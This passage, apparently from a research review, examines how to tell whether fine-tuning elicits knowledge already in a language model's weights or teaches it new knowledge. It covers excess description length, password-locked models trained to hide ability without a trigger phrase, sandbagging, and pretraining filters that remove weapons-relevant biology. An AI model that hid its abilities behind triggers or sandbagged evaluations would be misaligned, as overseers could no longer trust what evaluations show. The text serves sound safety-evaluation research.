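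Too high a learning rate, or training long past the best stopping point, can break the condition. Gekhman and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts for 50 epochs, which made it much worse on facts it had known well and could easily have produced a negative EDL.

The derivation also assumes that the training and test questions come from the same source. A tester who trains the model on facts it knows well, but tests it on a random selection of facts, violates this assumption. The training answers then take few bits to encode and the test answers take many, so EDL can be negative even if the training helped. To use EDL with that design, the tester would have to measure the final loss on other facts the model knows well, and report the effect on the random selection separately.

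### Random labels, rules and separate facts

In the first of several simple cases that Donoway and colleagues work through, each answer is picked at random from eight options. Each answer takes 3 bits to encode before training. The model may memorize all of them, but the answer to a new question still takes 3 bits, so the EDL for $n$ answers is $3n - 3n = 0$. This suggests an easy way to check a real result. If the tester shuffles the answers among the training questions and trains again, EDL should fall to nearly zero, as it did in Donoway and colleagues' experiments.

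At the other extreme, a single example can be enough. The question "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and one solved example shows which kind of answer the tester wants. Suppose a model considers eight such rules equally likely, and each gives a different answer to the first question. The correct answer then takes 3 bits to encode and shows which rule is right. If the model can apply that rule perfectly, its test loss drops to zero and its EDL is 3 bits, even though it saves bits on every later question. So little information can improve the model this much only because it could already follow all eight rules.

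Even a yes-or-no answer can settle the matter. If only one of the eight rules gives "yes", then "yes" has a probability of 1/8 and costs 3 bits. "No" would cost only 0.19 bits and rule out a single rule, so the average cost is about half a bit. (The paper's formal version of this case assumes that exactly one rule fits the answer and that the rules divide evenly among the possible answers. Both can be true only if there are as many rules as answers.)

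Many tasks instead consist of separate pieces that a model has to learn one by one. Suppose there are $K$ pieces, each training example covers one of them at random, and knowing a piece saves $\Delta$ bits on questions about it. The expected result is then roughly

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{EDL}] \approx K\Delta\left[1-\left(1+\frac{n}{K}\right)e^{-n/K}\right].$$

The river questions might cover 100 provinces, each with one lake that all its rivers drain into, and knowing that lake would save 3 bits on each question about the province. A training set of 20 rivers then gives an EDL of about 5 bits, or 0.26 per example. With 179 rivers it is 160 bits, or 0.9 per example, and with 1,000 it is 300 bits, or 0.3 per example. EDL per example first rises, because covering more provinces makes the model better at new questions, and then falls once most examples repeat what the model has learned.

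Donoway and colleagues treat an early rise of this kind as a sign of teaching. When training only elicits an ability, EDL per example should fall from the start. In the five-example run above, the loss had fallen to 0.6 after one example. Stopping there would have given an EDL of about 1.4 bits per example, compared with 0.4 over all five.

For unrelated facts, the result depends on whether the test questions can repeat the training facts. If training and test questions both come from the same 1,000 rivers, and each answer contains 3 bits of information, teaching the model all the answers takes about 3,000 bits. If the test uses held-out rivers, memorizing thousands of other rivers doesn't lower the model's test loss, apart from what it learns about the format or general patterns. EDL then stays close to zero, as it does for random labels.

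A low EDL in a test on held-out facts could mean that a few bits were enough to bring out stored facts, or that the model learned only facts that didn't help with the test. A tester can tell these apart by the test loss, which falls substantially only in the first case.

The losses from the first pass through a set of unrelated facts also serve as a held-out test, because the model predicts each answer before it trains on it. If the average loss is lower on the last 50 rivers than on the first 50, the earlier rivers cannot have caused the drop by supplying the later answers. This works only if each fact appears once per pass. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained on five wordings of each fact, so by the later wordings their model had usually already seen the answer.

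### Experiments with EDL

*Bits That Count*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, reports the experiments that accompany this theory. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best achievable performance. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In their preview of the results, Donoway and colleagues list models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories families with 1 to 14 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to much larger models.

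Such experiments can be circular. If researchers sort tasks into elicitation and teaching by how fast a model learns them, the two groups should be expected to need different amounts of information. One experiment avoids this by changing what the model knows. The researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator, and then fine-tuned it on the target task. The earlier training reduced the information thresholds by a factor of about 10 to 100, and EDL per example changed from the pattern expected of teaching to the one expected of elicitation. This is better evidence than a comparison of different tasks, because the difference comes from the prior training. However, the skill follows a single rule, so the result is little evidence of how EDL would behave for thousands of separate facts.

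Compared with full fine-tuning, LoRA began to fall behind once EDL passed a threshold of about 0.01–0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit per parameter for teaching. An adapter (the set of weights that LoRA adds) with 10,000 parameters would therefore begin to fall behind at about 100–1,000 bits for elicitation and more than 10,000 bits for teaching.

The threshold for teaching could plausibly be a storage limit. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, which is of the same order. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* likewise describes broad agreement that LoRA does worse when a dataset is too large for its weights to store. The lower threshold is harder to explain. An adapter that can store 10,000 bits of new knowledge should have plenty of room for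 1,000 bits that bring out knowledge the model already has. Perhaps a few weights can store enough information but have too little influence on the rest of the model for it to take full effect. Donoway and colleagues leave open why the thresholds exist.

### How few parameters are enough

Another way to limit how much a model can learn is to train only a few of its weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, did this with randomly chosen parameters. It measured the share of the gap between the pretrained model's score, $s_0$, and the score after full fine-tuning, $s_{\text{full}}$, that training only $P$ parameters recovers:

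$$R(P) = \frac{s_P - s_0}{s_{\text{full}} - s_0}.$$

Training 10–100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Across several model families, sizes and kinds of task, the share recovered fitted a logistic curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off as more parameters were trained. These counts are upper bounds on the number needed, since a better choice of parameters might recover as much with fewer.

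At Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits per parameter, 100 parameters can store 200 bits. An identifier from the 18,961-entry medical catalogue that Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used takes about 14 bits if the model has no information about which one is right. So 100 parameters have room for about 14 identifiers, and a large gain on hundreds of separate facts would be hard to explain by teaching. But 10,000 parameters could store 20,000 bits, more than the roughly 11,400 needed for all 800 terms in that study. The 50% result is therefore much better evidence of elicitation than the 95% result.

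This calculation is rough, because the estimate of 2 bits did not come from fine-tuning a few weights in a finished model. A parameter stored with 32-bit precision could in principle hold 32 bits, so 100 parameters could hold over 200 identifiers. For a skill, even 200 bits might be enough to teach a short rule.

The choice of baseline matters too, because training a handful of parameters may often raise the score only about as much as a good prompt would. In the invented river test, the model scored 40% zero-shot, 55% with prompting, and 80% after fine-tuning. Recovering half of the gap between the zero-shot and fine-tuned scores would take it to 60%, only 5 points above the prompting score.

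In an earlier paper, *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) trained only 200 numbers and used a fixed random projection to turn them into changes to all the weights of RoBERTa. This reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Guessing on a yes-or-no task already gives more than half of any realistic full score, so the 90% figure is less remarkable than it looks. They also found that larger models tended to need fewer dimensions after the same number of pretraining updates. This is consistent with larger models having more to elicit, since teaching the same task should not take less information just because a model is bigger.

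There is probably no fixed number of parameters that separates elicitation from teaching. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) reports that nearly identical image models needed more dimensions to train on a dataset with 100 categories than on one with 10. It also reports a sharp transition when fine-tuning a very small language model, but warns against extending that result to large ones.

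*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, the study with the 29 reasoning traces, also tested training with few parameters. It reports that the smallest form of LoRA, with 0.03% as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning, still produced substantial gains in the 32-billion-parameter model. However, 0.03% of 32 billion is about 10 million parameters, which can store far more information than 29 traces contain. The result shows that the large model could benefit from the traces without having all its weights trained, but the traces may still have taught it something.

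The comparison with smaller models is more informative. Versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved little or got worse when fine-tuned on the same traces. The paper suggests that reasoning may already be partly latent in the larger model. That seems reasonable, but it may also be that larger models learn more from each example. A small model is a poor reference model for a large one because the two differ in much more than the ability being studied.

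### Settings, thresholds and mixtures

EDL depends on the training procedure as well as on what the model knows. Suppose the tester repeats the five-example run with a much lower learning rate, and the first-pass losses are 2.0, 1.8, 1.6, 1.5 and 1.3 bits. Further epochs then bring the test loss down to the same 0.4. The first-pass total is 8.2 bits and the EDL is 6.2, three times the earlier result, although the model started and finished with the same performance. Batch size also affects EDL. If all five examples are in one batch, the model predicts all of them before any training, at 2.0 bits each, and the EDL is 8 bits.

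Donoway and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and advise keeping the training algorithm fixed in any comparison. They consider the dependence desirable because some algorithms do extract information more efficiently. But it complicates tests for latent knowledge, because a high EDL might only mean that the tester trained inefficiently. Testers can reduce this problem by trying several settings and taking the lowest EDL among those that reach the same final loss. Picking the lowest of several noisy results biases the estimate downward, which a repeat run with the chosen settings would reveal.

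Nobody has established how many bits separate elicitation from teaching. For the same improvement, 2 bits clearly points to elicitation and 800 bits to teaching, but 50 bits could be either. Elicitation might take 50 bits if the task is unusual and the model has to choose between many interpretations, and teaching might take that few if the missing rule is simple. A reference model would help here as well. If a similar model without the knowledge needs 5,000 bits to reach the same loss, then 50 bits is strong evidence of elicitation, but it is hardly any evidence if that model needs only 60.

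The pattern of EDL per example is supposed to help when the total is ambiguous, but it depends on which dataset sizes the tester tries. Suppose the loss starts at $L_0$ and falls in a straight line until the model has mastered the task after $m$ examples. For training sets smaller than that, EDL per example is roughly

$$\frac{L_0\, n}{2m},$$

which rises with $n$ whether or not the model had the ability beforehand. If elicitation takes 20 examples, EDL per example will rise up to about 20 and fall afterwards. A tester who starts at 50 sees only the fall, and one who stops at 20 sees only the rise that should indicate teaching. Learning the answer format can also produce an early fall even when the rest is teaching.

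Mixed cases are worse because the taught part dominates the count. Suppose 700 of 1,000 training questions test knowledge the model already has, and eliciting it takes 2 bits in total. The other 300 require new knowledge, with an average excess loss of 0.8 bits. The EDL is then $2 + 240 = 242$ bits, which looks like teaching, even though most of the improvement may have come from elicitation. Computing EDL separately for each group would show the difference, but only if the tester can sort the questions that way.

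Rare abilities are also easy to miss. A rule that saves 2 bits on 5% of the questions lowers the average loss by only 0.1 bits. If those questions are the dangerous ones in a safety test, the tester should measure them separately.

Finally, EDL measures how well a model predicts the answers, which is not quite the same as how well it performs. In the experiment with reasoning traces, the smaller models' loss on new examples improved even where their reasoning scores did not, so their EDL could have been clearly positive without any useful gain. Donoway and colleagues also stress that EDL does not show how a model improved, so EDL alone cannot establish whether the model recalled a fact or exploited a statistical pattern.

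### Elicitation as a change of probabilities

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, focus on what a model can produce instead of how much information it needs. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviors it can produce in practice with limited attempts and computing power. They call training elicitation if it makes some of these behaviors more likely, and capability creation if it adds behaviors to the set. Capability creation is broader than teaching because it also includes gains from search or tools.

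They describe training with a formula borrowed from physics, where free energy combines a system's energy with its disorder. Let $p_0(y\mid x)$ be the original model's probability of giving response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $R(x,y)$ a reward for that response. Many forms of reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own responses, look for new probabilities $q$ that earn a high reward without moving too far from the original ones. With $\beta$ as the strength of that restriction, the best solution is

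$$q(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each original probability by a factor that depends on the reward. It cannot do anything with a response whose original probability is zero.

This can produce large gains without adding any new ability. Suppose a model solves a problem in one of 500 attempts, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. By the formula, training with $\beta = 0.2$ raises the chance of success from 0.2% to about 23%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the chance rises to 98%, so someone who asks the model once before and once after training would probably see failure turn into success, even though the model could already solve the problem occasionally.

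Li and Liu distinguish four situations. A behavior may already be common, in which case training only makes it more reliable. It may be rare but still appear when the tester samples often enough, as in the example above. It may lie behind a barrier, a long series of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling almost never completes. Or the model may be unable to produce it at all without new information. They count the first two as elicitation. Crossing a barrier requires changing how the model generates its attempts, for example by adding a search that saves promising partial solutions, rewards for intermediate steps, or access to tools.

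The same formula applies to supervised fine-tuning, with demonstrations in place of the reward. Whether this training elicits existing abilities or creates new ones depends on where the demonstrations come from. Demonstrations that the model could have written itself mostly make its existing behavior more reliable, whereas solutions from a stronger model or an extensive search may contain steps it would never have found. It would therefore be useful to know how likely the 32-billion-parameter model was, on its own, to produce traces similar to the 29 from DeepSeek R1.

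The weak point of this account is its reliance on a sampling budget. A response with a probability of 0.3% will probably not appear in 50 attempts but very likely will in 1,000. The same training could therefore count as creation for a tester who makes 50 attempts and as elicitation for one who makes 1,000. Li and Liu accept that accessible support depends on the budget, and present it as a diagnostic concept that can be measured in more than one way.

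For facts, the definition can go wrong in both directions. If fine-tuning brought out an answer that *Inside-Out* could find only through a model's internal states, that would count as creation, even though the knowledge was probably already in the weights. A model that knows nothing about a river can also name its lake by luck in 1 of 20 attempts. Teaching it the right lake would then look like elicitation, because the model already gave the correct answer some of the time. The definition works better for long solutions, which a model is very unlikely to produce by chance.

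### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning has greatly improved language models' performance in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it gives models new abilities or only surfaces existing ones. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the second view. It points out that a model given supervised fine-tuning on only 1,000 samples matched the reasoning performance of OpenAI's o1-preview, and argues that the most natural explanation is that the pretrained weights already contained the ability. It concludes that pretraining sets the ceiling for all later training, including reinforcement learning.

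This is too strong as a claim about all later training. Gekhman and colleagues' model eventually learned every fact in its training set that it had not known, so fine-tuning can add facts. Demonstrations of reasoning might add methods in the same way, and 1,000 long samples can contain a lot of information. The argument is more convincing for reinforcement learning that stays close to the original model and rewards only the final answer, because there is nothing to reinforce if the model never finds a correct solution.

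The opposing view is that rewards can create new abilities, because checking a solution is often easier than writing one. A program that tests code can reward a strategy that no person has demonstrated, and the model can then build on it. Li and Liu agree that new abilities can arise this way, but attribute them to combining rewards with search, tools or interaction, not to rewards alone. Both sides can accept that a reward makes rare successes common, but they disagree about whether repeating this process can help a model find solutions that were practically out of reach at the start.

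Counting bits doesn't settle the dispute. A reward that only marks an attempt as right or wrong supplies at most 1 bit per attempt on average. If the model succeeds once in 500 attempts, the reward supplies about 0.02 bits per attempt, or around 20 bits over 1,000 attempts. That is little enough to suggest elicitation, but a run with millions of attempts could supply enough to teach the model a great deal. Donoway and colleagues developed EDL only for supervised fine-tuning and note that extending it to reinforcement learning would need further work.

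A more direct test is to give the original model many attempts at the problems that only the trained model solves reliably. If the original eventually solves nearly all of them, training mostly made rare solutions common. The tester has to check the reasoning as well as the answer, because a model can guess correctly by chance. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model that guesses uniformly at random has about a 63% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,000 attempts. If the original model never succeeds, the result is less conclusive, since more attempts or a better prompt might have worked.

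The dispute matters less for stored facts. Reinforcement learning can teach a fact by trial and error, for instance by rewarding the model when it happens to guess which of 20 lakes a river flows into. But rewards for some rivers give the model no information about unrelated ones, so a test on held-out facts works as it does with supervised fine-tuning. The training may also improve the model's reasoning, so the tester should let the original model think before answering too.

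## Checking the method on models whose contents are known

A tester who fine-tunes an ordinary model rarely knows which facts its weights contain, so they can't check whether the test gave the right result. Researchers have therefore built models whose contents are known. In some, they hid an ability that the model demonstrably has, so fine-tuning should restore it. In others, they kept a subject out of the pretraining text, and the model should show no knowledge of that subject after fine-tuning unless the fine-tuning itself teaches it.

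### Abilities behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. If a prompt began and ended with "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", the model was trained to imitate good answers. If the password was missing or wrong (such as "Swordfish are the best fish"), it was trained to imitate a much weaker model. The score with the password shows how much ability the model has. Someone without the password sees only the weak answers and has to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning.

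Most of these models had about 7 billion parameters. Their tasks were to write programs, solve mathematics problems, explain the mistake in a piece of code, or answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The researchers took the fine-tuning demonstrations from separate problems, so the demonstrations did not include the test answers.

On the three tasks with long answers, one demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four. One solved programming problem can't teach a model to program, so nearly all of this gain must have come from ability the model already had.

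For the explanations of faulty code, the locked model's score levelled off well below its score with the password, probably because of the demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues had used reinforcement learning to make the hidden ability as strong as possible, which worked better than training on the reference explanations. When they fine-tuned the locked model on explanations from the strong model instead, it came very close to its full score.

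Unlike the other tasks, MMLU took a few hundred examples to recover most of the performance. This matters here because MMLU is the closest of these tasks to a test of factual knowledge. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice example is less informative than a written answer and easier to memorize. A choice among four equally likely letters carries only 2 bits, far less than a program of several hundred tokens can carry.

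But the shortage of information can't be the whole explanation. Suppose the hidden behavior gives the correct letter a probability of 0.6 and the visible behavior gives it 0.25. Each correct label then favors the hidden behavior by a factor of 2.4, so five favor it by a factor of about 80. An ideal learner that only had to choose between the two behaviors would need five or ten labels rather than hundreds.

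Fine-tuning is not an ideal learner, and a model can fit a handful of letters by memorizing them, without changing how it answers anything else. How easily the training data can be memorized may therefore matter more than how many bits it contains. Deeb and Roger found that training on whole questions recovered more than training on letters alone, which is consistent with either explanation.

The river questions have short answers too, so a tester who sees no gain after 20 training examples has learned little. A few hundred examples would be a more sensible minimum.

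### Poor demonstrations and unfamiliar topics

Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes. The locked models then performed better than Llama 7B but worse than they did with the password, and adding more demonstrations did not help. The researchers think imitating Llama 7B in full, including its errors, may have been too hard for the locked models.

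Poor demonstrations are less of a problem for facts that a tester can look up. They matter most when nobody can supply good answers, for example because the model's hidden ability exceeds the testers' own. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. A low score in such a test might be due to poor demonstrations.

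A tester who can recognize good answers but can't write them can use reinforcement learning instead. In one version, the researchers had the locked model attempt 640 problems, trained it on the best 64 answers, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the performance on programming and explaining mistakes. It worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to learn from because the model it was imitating was so weak.

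Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether the effect of training carries over to other kinds of questions by fine-tuning locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single area. Training on one branch of mathematics, or on one level of difficulty, unlocked the others just as well as training on a mixture. The effect also carried over between mathematics and programming. On MMLU, it depended on the training subject, so a tester with factual questions can't assume that training on any subject will work.

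Unlocking also spread when each area had its own password. This is more surprising, because the model could have learned to keep the areas separate. However, those locks worked less well from the start. They reduced scores less when the password was absent, and scores were lower when it was present.

### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared fine-tuning with prompting and activation steering, neither of which changes a model's weights. Activation steering changes the model's internal activations while it runs. They tested these methods on password-locked models and on a new kind of locked model that was harder to unlock. They made the new kind using circuit-breaking, which retrains a model so that its internal activations on unwanted material no longer resemble the original ones.

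On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the full ability of both kinds of model, while steering failed. On programming, only fine-tuning brought out the hidden ability of the circuit-broken models. The results also suggested that combining techniques helps, but Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have access to do it.

The length of the answers might explain why prompting did worse on programming. A multiple-choice answer needs only one good token, while a program needs hundreds in a row. If a prompt had a 99% chance of keeping the model in its strong mode at each token, the model would stay in that mode through a 300-token program only about 5% of the time.

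On the multiple-choice questions, a tester who started with a weak prompt would have found a large performance gap, but a better prompt would have removed much of it.

Greenblatt and colleagues, by contrast, found that a few solved examples in the prompt were sometimes not enough to make their models answer well on MMLU. Those models had learned to answer badly even after a correct example, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The researchers also made no special effort to make the models resist clever prompts, and they consider the models a poor way to test prompting methods.

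### Gains from weak answers

The oddest result came when Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on a few answers from the *weak* model, which the locked models were already imitating. This check should have had no effect, but the locked models' scores rose on two of the four tasks.

In a follow-up experiment, the same researchers trained a locked model on two weak answers to mathematics problems for 200 steps, long enough to memorize them, and its score on other problems rose substantially. A model can't learn to solve other problems better from two weak answers, so the improvement must have come from ability already in the weights.

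Nobody has fully explained why training on a few weak answers brings out the hidden strong behavior. Adding random noise to the weights did not have the same effect, so disrupting the lock at random is not enough. Training on 64 weak answers at once helped less than training on a few. Part of the explanation may be that a weak answer still contains some good steps, which the hidden strong behavior predicts better than the visible weak behavior does. Training only on tokens that the weak behavior predicted better shrank the effect by about half. The weak answers may therefore have steered the model toward the strong behavior without containing the skill itself.

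The effect was small compared with that of good demonstrations, and it was strongest after four times as many epochs as the researchers used with good demonstrations, so it can explain only a small part of their main results. But it complicates the use of poor answers as a control. A tester might fine-tune a second copy of the model on poor answers, assume that any gain comes from practice with the format, and subtract it. If the poor answers also bring out hidden ability, the subtraction removes some of what the tester wants to measure. A reference model that lacks the knowledge avoids this problem.

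### Models that never read the material

Invented facts, like Deeb and Roger's random birthdays, are certain to be absent from an untrained model. To get a model that lacks *real* knowledge, researchers have to remove that knowledge from the pretraining text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that could be relevant to weapons. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. A strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8–9% of documents. A weak filter used a second check in the last stage of pretraining to put some harmless documents back. They trained another model on the unfiltered text.

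The table below shows their scores on the biology questions from WMDP before any fine-tuning. Guessing would give 25%.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Questions that other models could answer from the options alone | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| Remaining questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Options scored one at a time | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

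The filtered models scored about 40% on the full set, 15 points above chance, even though they had read little or nothing on the subject. Much of this probably came from shortcuts, since always choosing the longest option scores 46%. In the last row, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each option without showing it the others, so it couldn't compare them. The filtered models then scored about as well as guessing. The unfiltered model also did worse in this format, so the format might miss a small amount of remaining knowledge.

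The filters lowered the models' general performance only slightly. On MMLU, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the weakly filtered model 44.8%, and the strongly filtered model 43.2%.

O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit-breaking to the unfiltered model, which lowered its biology scores without changing its pretraining data. They then fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the biology questions, which makes this close to a test on held-out facts. The circuit-broken model quickly regained its knowledge, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. In this case, the method correctly distinguished hidden knowledge from absent knowledge.

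They also fine-tuned the models directly on scientific papers about the removed subject. These included sources that the question writers had used, so the training could teach the answers, but the filtered models still resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of it. That is over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining could resist. The slow rise in the filtered models' scores suggests that they had to learn the material, while the other models mostly had to recover it.

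Another of their tests needs no training. They wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well, so they could understand the material and mainly lacked the facts. The circuit-broken models often failed even though the passage contained the answer. If a model has received some unknown treatment, failing such questions suggests that something is blocking the subject, although the model could also be too weak to understand the passage.

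### Relearning curves

Filtered models make it possible to measure how long a model takes to learn the material for the first time, a baseline that measures of relearning speed usually lack. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried several ways of removing biology. They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all of Wikipedia.

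| How the researchers removed biology | Steps to catch up | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after pretraining (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter (biology articles only) | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter (also medicine, chemistry and earth science) | 350 | 92 million |
| Localizing biology, then deleting it | 350 | 92 million |

The last method trains the model on biology articles during pretraining, but those labelled as biology can change only a small set of weights reserved for that subject. Setting those weights to zero afterwards removes most of what the model learned about biology. The model then relearned biology as slowly as one that had never been trained on the biology articles. Knowledge can therefore be removed from a model without making relearning noticeably faster, at least if the researchers plan for its removal from the start.

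Ebbinghaus' savings formula applies directly to these figures. If the strict filter shows what first learning costs, the unlearned model saved

$$\frac{92-13}{92} = 86\%$$

of the work. The strictly filtered model also had to catch up on some related science, so 92 million tokens may be slightly too high a baseline. Using the weak filter's 85 million instead gives 85%, so the choice hardly matters. It also hardly matters that the two filters differ by 25 steps. All the step counts are multiples of 25, so the difference might be no more than the interval between two measurements.

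These models were far too small to answer questions like those in WMDP, so Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text. A model can get better at this by picking up the style and vocabulary of biology articles before it learns many facts. The 86% saving therefore applies to biology text as a whole, and the saving on facts could be larger or smaller.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual medical tokens, rather than whole documents, out of the training data for models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The filtered models were also ten times more robust to fine-tuning than models treated with a leading unlearning method.

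In all three studies, fine-tuning took roughly seven to ten times longer, or more, to teach the material to models that had never learned it than to restore it in models where it had been suppressed. The ratio depends on the unlearning method. The newer methods that Xiao and colleagues tested are much harder to reverse, and a model treated with one might relearn almost as slowly as a filtered one. Fast relearning, compared with a filtered model, is therefore good evidence that knowledge remained, but slow relearning is weaker evidence that it was absent.

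Knowledge can also be absent to different degrees. Rathi and Radford measure this by how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. After document filtering, their largest model did only as well as an unfiltered one trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. After token filtering, the fraction was less than 1/7,000.

Ordinary documents often contain bits of information about other subjects. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. A model trained on filtered data may likewise know a few of the facts that its developers meant to remove. If a tester uses it as a reference model, some of its gain from fine-tuning could be real recall, and the tester would slightly underestimate the target model's latent knowledge by subtracting that gain.

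### Whether artificial cases resemble natural ones

The main objection to password-locked models is that they may be too easy to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues note that the lock may be a simple rule, whereas ordinary elicitation failures can depend on context in more complicated ways. They also trained the models to use the hidden ability whenever the password appeared, which probably made it unusually prominent. They consider their results more informative about deliberately hidden ability than about ordinary elicitation failures.

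The lock might also be shallow, because fine-tuning often makes only superficial changes. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with 18 million parameters to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Some learned the task first and the lock afterwards, while others learned both from the start. Unlocking the second group took two to four times as much data, though still only a small amount. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, since a toy task in a tiny model is very different from factual recall in a large one.

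Evidence from ordinary facts is more worrying. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, training on other facts brought out only about one in seven WeaklyKnown facts, whereas a single demonstration could restore most of an ability hidden by a password lock. A password lock works like a switch, and Greenblatt and colleagues found that the lock even affected subjects they had left out of the locking data. Training that flips the switch restores everything the lock hid. A rare fact that left a faint trace in the weights has no such switch, and training on other facts may do nothing to strengthen its trace.

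Some natural failures, however, do work like a switch. LLaMA3-70B withheld about half of the correct answers it could otherwise have given about well-known entities when a prompt allowed it to answer "unsure". A single learned habit, such as being cautious or answering in the wrong format, may likewise hide many facts. Password-locked models are a reasonable stand-in for these cases, but a poor one for a model that recalls some rivers easily and others hardly at all.

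Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, could be harder to undo than either. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that sandbag because of goals that emerged in training or because of their reasoning in context. A method that fails on password-locked models is therefore unlikely to work on these other models, and one that succeeds may still fail on them.

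Filtered models are also unusual because they lack a whole subject. An ordinary model that doesn't know where one river ends has usually read about rivers, lakes and the region, and only has to link two names it already knows. It could learn the missing fact much faster than a filtered model could learn biology. So learning faster than a filtered model is good evidence of latent knowledge of a subject, but not of a single fact. For single facts, models like those in Zhou's experiment are a better reference, because they had seen the same names and answers but never together.

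## Gains that do not come from stored knowledge

Fine-tuning can raise a score quickly without making any stored facts more accessible, even if the training facts reveal nothing about the test facts. The training and test questions usually still share an answer format, a type of test and a range of likely answers, and a model can learn any of these from fairly few examples. A reference model that lacks the facts will show many of the same gains, but it doesn't show which of these causes produced them.

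### Answer format

Suppose every training answer reads "It flows into Lake X", while the model would normally write only the name. The loss on the opening words is 6 bits in the first example, 2 in the second, and almost nothing after that. The loss on the lake's name stays at 4 bits because the model learns nothing about where rivers go. The loss on the whole answer still falls from 10 bits to 4 after two examples, and the EDL over 20 examples is 8 bits. A tester could easily conclude, wrongly, that fine-tuning had elicited stored facts.

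Donoway and colleagues treat format as what a model learns first in a task, because format is so predictable. They recommend scoring only the tokens that carry the answer, or putting all answers into a standard form. If the tester scores only the lake's name, the loss stays at 4 bits throughout and the EDL is zero. This doesn't help when the mismatch is in the name itself, as with "Lac Léman". The tester can then regrade the old answers with a more lenient rule and see how much of the gain disappears.

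Prompt format can account for much of an apparent gain from training, even in mathematics. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested open Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. The official chat template, which wraps each question in the markers of a conversation, substantially lowered the scores of the base models, which had not been trained on conversations. Reinforcement learning then seemed to improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B a great deal, but much of the improvement only brought it back to the score it had reached without the template. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also describes Qwen-Math as highly sensitive to the prompt, for example to leaving out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box.

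### Practice with the type of test

A model can also get better at a type of test, such as choosing among lettered options. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied this in 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They used MMLU and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems that take several steps, and modelled accuracy $A$ as

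$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r,$$

where $C$ is the computing power used in pretraining, $c_e$ the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and $r$ the score from guessing. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Every model then received the same practice, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models gained much more, and the newer models' lead shrank until it was no longer statistically significant. Models also moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K rankings, with a maximum of 21, and an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU rankings, with a maximum of 16.

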